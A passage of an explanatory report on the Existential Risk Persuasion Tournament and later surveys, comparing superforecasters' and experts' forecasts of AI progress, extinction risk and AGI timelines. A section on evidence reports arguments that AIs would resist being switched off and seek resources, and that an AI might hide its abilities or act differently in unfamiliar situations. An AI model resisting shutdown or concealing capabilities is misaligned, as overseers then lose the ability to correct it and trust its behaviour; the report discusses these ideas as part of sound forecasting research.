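The two groups agree less than their totals suggest, because the category is so broad. The skeptics gave a 4% chance that people would use AI to make life miserable by 2100, for instance through a global surveillance state, while the concerned group gave 2%. But the skeptics gave only a 0.02% chance that an AI would intentionally wipe out humanity by then, and the concerned group gave 12%. The disagreement went beyond whether a few people would survive. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60%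 of humanity within five years, at some point before 2100, the skeptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%.

The researchers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines what happens in the world. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, even though both groups expected very capable AI this century. Three skeptics answered "never". In follow-up interviews and written comments, skeptics again pointed to physical work and to the tasks that would still need people. They also thought that societies might decide not to use powerful AI widely, or that it would cost too much. Two said they would expect faster progress if AI could learn from sensory data as people do, because they doubted that reading more text would improve it much.

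Part of the 405-year gap may come from the question's wording. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study asked whether "displace" covered people who follow the advice of AIs that serve their interests, or people who gradually turn themselves into AIs. Some skeptics did expect humans and AI to merge over time, which would leave no clear date of displacement. The thousand-year forecasts need even more caution, since most of the evidence on forecasting skill comes from questions that resolve within two years.

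### Different ideas of good evidence

Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would die out within a lifetime. They assumed change would be slow, and thought even a brilliant invention takes a long time to spread. The concerned group thought it would be extraordinary for people to carry on safely alongside something more intelligent than themselves.

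A participant called Teshi described how this affected the forecasts. A skeptic lists the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, estimates the chance of each and multiplies them, which gives a low probability of extinction. A concerned forecaster does the same with the things that must go right for humanity to survive, and gets a low probability of survival. Four steps with a 60% chance each give about 13%, whether they lead to extinction or survival. Multiplying doesn't show which list is right, and both results are too low if the steps tend to happen together.

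The skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments, including the one for instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all seek resources and resist being switched off because both help with almost any goal. They accepted that this could happen but wanted to see it in practice before treating it as likely, and some argued that deception and violence have too many drawbacks to be useful for most goals. They also expected an AI trained on human data to pick up human values. A concerned participant called Stella replied that a model could imitate human behaviour without copying the thinking behind it, and might act very differently in an unfamiliar situation.

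The skeptics have a fair point about theory, and Stella conceded when summarising their case that arguments of this type "are often wrong". But waiting for a demonstration is only safe if it comes before the disaster, and Ume's point that an AI might hide its abilities is a reason to doubt that the demonstration would come in time.

Rosenberg and colleagues think these broader differences explain part of the dispute. Their evidence comes mostly from reading what participants wrote, and they didn't test whether the same people would divide the same way on subjects other than AI. They also don't know why some people trust theory and others trust precedent, though they suggest professional training, personality and social incentives as possible reasons.

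### Explaining the stalemate

In their 2025 journal article on the tournament, the XPT's organisers suggested that participants may have changed their minds so little because they were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and felt freer to do so on questions where the outcome was unlikely to embarrass them. They argued that the lack of movement would be harder to explain if participants had been carefully weighing evidence about the distant future. As support, they noted that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

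That pattern fits the organisers' suggestion that both sides were protecting their opinions, but it also fits an honest belief that AI will become dangerous only once it is much more capable. And it concerns only the worried side, so it doesn't show that the superforecasters were protecting their opinions.

The follow-up study allows a simpler explanation. Participants began with very different assumptions and, as Rosenberg and colleagues observe, got little new evidence from reading and discussion. Even careful reasoners could stay far apart under those conditions. The researchers don't rule out motives, though, and these may have differed between the groups. Someone who works on AI safety could have more to lose by deciding that the danger is tiny than a superforecaster would by moving from 0.1% to 2%. The superforecaster might still lose standing with other superforecasters, whose opinions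 these skeptics valued highly.

Scholars who set out to resolve a dispute together also often fail to agree. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), about 34% of scholars asked whether such projects had shifted anyone's beliefs described some change, 24% described none, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. Some of these scholars had run studies together and had results that showed when each side's theory held. The skeptics and the concerned group had no such results, and most of their questions will not resolve until 2030.

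## How the forecasts fared and what superforecasters have said since

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. The total of 172 presumably counts each deadline within a question separately. The resolved questions cover AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and biological and nuclear weapons, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025).

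### The misses on AI

The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened on four tests of AI.

| Test | What AI had to do | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solve problems from school mathematics competitions | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | Answer questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
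| International Mathematical Olympiad | Reach gold-medal level by 2025 in the leading contest for school students | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, the superforecasters gave these results a 9.7% chance and the experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, and the superforecasters were further off on every test. The experts gave the QuALITY result a 43.5% chance, which is hardly a mistake.

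The International Mathematical Olympiad was the biggest surprise. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, less than three years after the forecasts closed. The superforecasters' median forecast for this was 2035, and the experts' was 2030.

One event that forecasters gave a 2.3% chance is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since about one in 43 such events should happen. Four misses in the same direction are stronger evidence. If the tests had been independent, the chance of all four results would be about three in 100,000 by the superforecasters' forecasts and about one in 500 by the experts'. But advances in language models raised the scores on all four tests, so the superforecasters made one large mistake about language models rather than four separate ones.

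Forecasters had made the same mistake before, in an experiment that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters and AI experts both underestimated progress on MATH and similar tests, and the true scores fell at the far high end of the range they had thought possible. AI has since gone well beyond school competitions. The forecaster Robert de Neufville noted in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that by August 2026 language models could solve important open problems in mathematics.

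The forecasts of spending also look low. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run of 2024 was $35 million, and that the median for experts from all fields was $60 million. Epoch's model of AI progress used $60 million as the figure for 2023. Epoch's range for annual growth would put the 2024 figure at about $80 million to $115 million.

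The experts had started with much higher forecasts on this question and lowered them after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs a little. So people in the XPT could change one another's minds, but here the debate probably made the experts' forecasts less accurate.

One team said forecasters differed mainly in their starting point. Those with low numbers began with what existing projects cost and applied a modest multiplier, while those with high numbers assumed that fast growth would continue until it reached the limits of company budgets. Another team calculated that a training run in line with the earlier trend would have cost at least $200 million in 2021, whereas GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million, and concluded that costs had flattened. Someone else pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google. These observations were sensible in the autumn of 2022 but were a poor guide to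 the next two years.

### The technologies that disappointed

On climate technology, the superforecasters' caution made them more accurate than the experts, though both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

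On all six of these questions, the superforecasters expected less progress than the specialists did. This suggests that they forecast slow progress in AI partly because they generally discount what specialists expect of their own field. The habit made their forecasts more accurate for hydrogen and carbon capture but less accurate for AI. It is reasonable for someone who can't tell which technologies will disappoint, but it doesn't help them anticipate when one is about to advance rapidly.

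The six questions are a small, non-random sample of the technologies people were excited about in 2022. The superforecasters were also too optimistic about climate technology, so they don't always underestimate progress. They were more cautious than the specialists, which helps only when the specialists are too optimistic.

The contrast may also arise because companies have to build hydrogen plants and capture machines, get permits for them and find buyers, whereas researchers can test a new AI model as soon as they finish training it. If so, the superforecasters' caution could still prove right about AI's effects on the physical economy, even though it was wrong about test scores.

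### Why the scores do not settle the dispute about risk

Across all resolved questions, the superforecasters and the experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts.

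However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Even the group medians did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute says the rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

This gives some support to both sides of the AI debate. The skeptics' view of extinction resembles the rule of predicting no change. The people who expected fast AI progress mostly extended trends, as Epoch's model did, though several XPT teams had argued against extending the trend in spending.

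The organisers hoped that accuracy on short-range questions would show whose long-range forecasts to trust, but so far it hasn't. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. People with better reciprocal scores had given lower estimates of risk, but people who were better at predicting real events had not. This removes some of the support for the low estimates without supporting the high ones. The test could have missed a weak link, because it had only 38 questions and few of them were about AI.

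The superforecasters' large error on the Olympiad question is evidence about how fast AI improves, which was the smaller part of the dispute. It does not show that they were also wrong about extinction, because none of the resolved questions tested whether a very capable AI would try to kill people or whether it would succeed.

When asked after the tournament to assume AGI by 2070, the superforecasters as a group put the risk of extinction at about 1%. A superforecaster could therefore admit to being completely wrong about how fast AI would progress and still hold that estimate without contradiction.

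The misses count against using past overoptimism about AI as a reason for doubt, because the people who expected the least from AI were the least accurate on these tests.

### How superforecasters' views of AI progress have changed

The best evidence on what superforecasters now think comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of surveys that the institute began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at AI companies. The institute also asks superforecasters and members of the public the same questions.

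LEAP uses a new sample, so its results may differ from the XPT's because it asked different people, as well as because people changed their minds. The experts in particular are a much broader group than the 30 or so AI specialists who volunteered for a tournament on existential risk. Agreement between superforecasters and experts in LEAP doesn't mean the two sides in the XPT have settled their differences.

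In the first three waves, from 2025, the superforecasters' answers were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' in 69% of the forecasts with a clear bearing on AI progress. The superforecasters expected less progress than the experts in 26% and more in 4%.

Superforecasters and experts still disagreed about driverless cars, a favourite example of the XPT's skeptics. The median superforecaster expected them to provide 8% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, while the median expert expected 20%. Superforecasters also gave a 14% chance that AI would match or surpass the best humans in most domains by 2030, compared with the experts' 23%. Some panelists repeated the old argument about hype, and one thought the hype peaked in 2025.

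The superforecasters were more optimistic than the experts about AI in medicine, so their caution about AI was not uniform. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), which included 58 superforecasters, their median forecast was that AI-discovered drugs would make up 45% of sales of recently approved American drugs in 2040. The experts' median was 25%.

By the spring of 2026, superforecasters had come to expect AI to have a larger impact. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) repeats a question from nine months earlier about AI's impact on society by 2040. It uses a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06,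 so a change of sample can't explain the increase. The increase was modest, and 74% of all participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

The same survey asked when most LEAP panelists would agree that AGI existed. To count as AGI, a system had to be commercially available, outperform a highly skilled professional at 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Superforecasters and experts both gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100. Assuming it came by then, superforecasters gave a median date of 2047 and experts 2050.

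The 2047 date is a median that assumes the panel agrees this century, which the forecasters gave an 80% chance, so their numbers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2047. In the XPT, superforecasters gave only a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed, and a 75% chance that he would by 2100. The later forecasters seem to expect AGI considerably earlier than the superforecasters of 2022 did, although the two groups' estimates for 2100 are similar. The comparison is rough because the two questions define AGI differently and rely on different judges.

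Superforecasters also expected faster progress than the experts did on a test by METR, which measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by how long a human expert would need. Their median date for AI succeeding 80% of the time on eight-hour tasks was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. Even these faster forecasts may prove too slow. The superforecasters expected the best AI to manage 3.5-hour tasks by the end of 2026, but before the survey closed in May, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

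Superforecasters have also predicted when AI will surpass them at forecasting. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems' forecasts with those that superforecasters made in 2024. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' results on this test by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. In July, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably matched those results.

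Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, argues that the result is less impressive than it sounds. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving but are still compared with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that many superforecasters had raised similar doubts when they made their forecasts. They thought the test favoured AI because so many questions were about weather, sports and financial data, and because a system might pass by luck if enough systems tried. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but it is right that old human forecasts can't show how superforecasters would do against AI today.

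### What they have said about risk

The institute has published no large-scale repeat of the XPT's question about extinction from AI, so nobody knows whether the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% has changed. It may have risen, since they now expect AGI sooner, but that assumes they still reason as the XPT's superforecasters did after the tournament.

The nearest equivalent is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers a LEAP survey from May and June 2026 that used the XPT's definition of a catastrophe. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause one by 2100 if progress to 2030 was slow, and 10% if it was rapid, so these experts thought the danger depended partly on the speed of progress. In their written reasons, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. The summary gives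 no matching figures for superforecasters, and their views can't be inferred from the experts' answers.

Superforecasters gave a 70% chance that AI would cause a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050. Experts gave 62% and the public 35%. The most common expectation was that AI would introduce errors into critical infrastructure or help with cyberattacks. The XPT's threshold was far higher, at the death of 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. A forecaster can think that AI will probably cause a serious accident but is very unlikely to threaten civilisation.

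This fits with superforecasters' general optimism about AI. About 70% of them expected it to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public. They also continued to expect some government action, which had been one of the XPT participants' reasons for thinking the risk was low. The median superforecaster and the median expert both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

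The institute has also studied whether AI could help people cause biological disasters, in *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). Superforecasters' and specialists' forecasts on this subject and on cybersecurity have so far been fairly close. But both subjects mainly concern people using AI to do harm, whereas the XPT's widest disagreement was over whether AI could cause human extinction.
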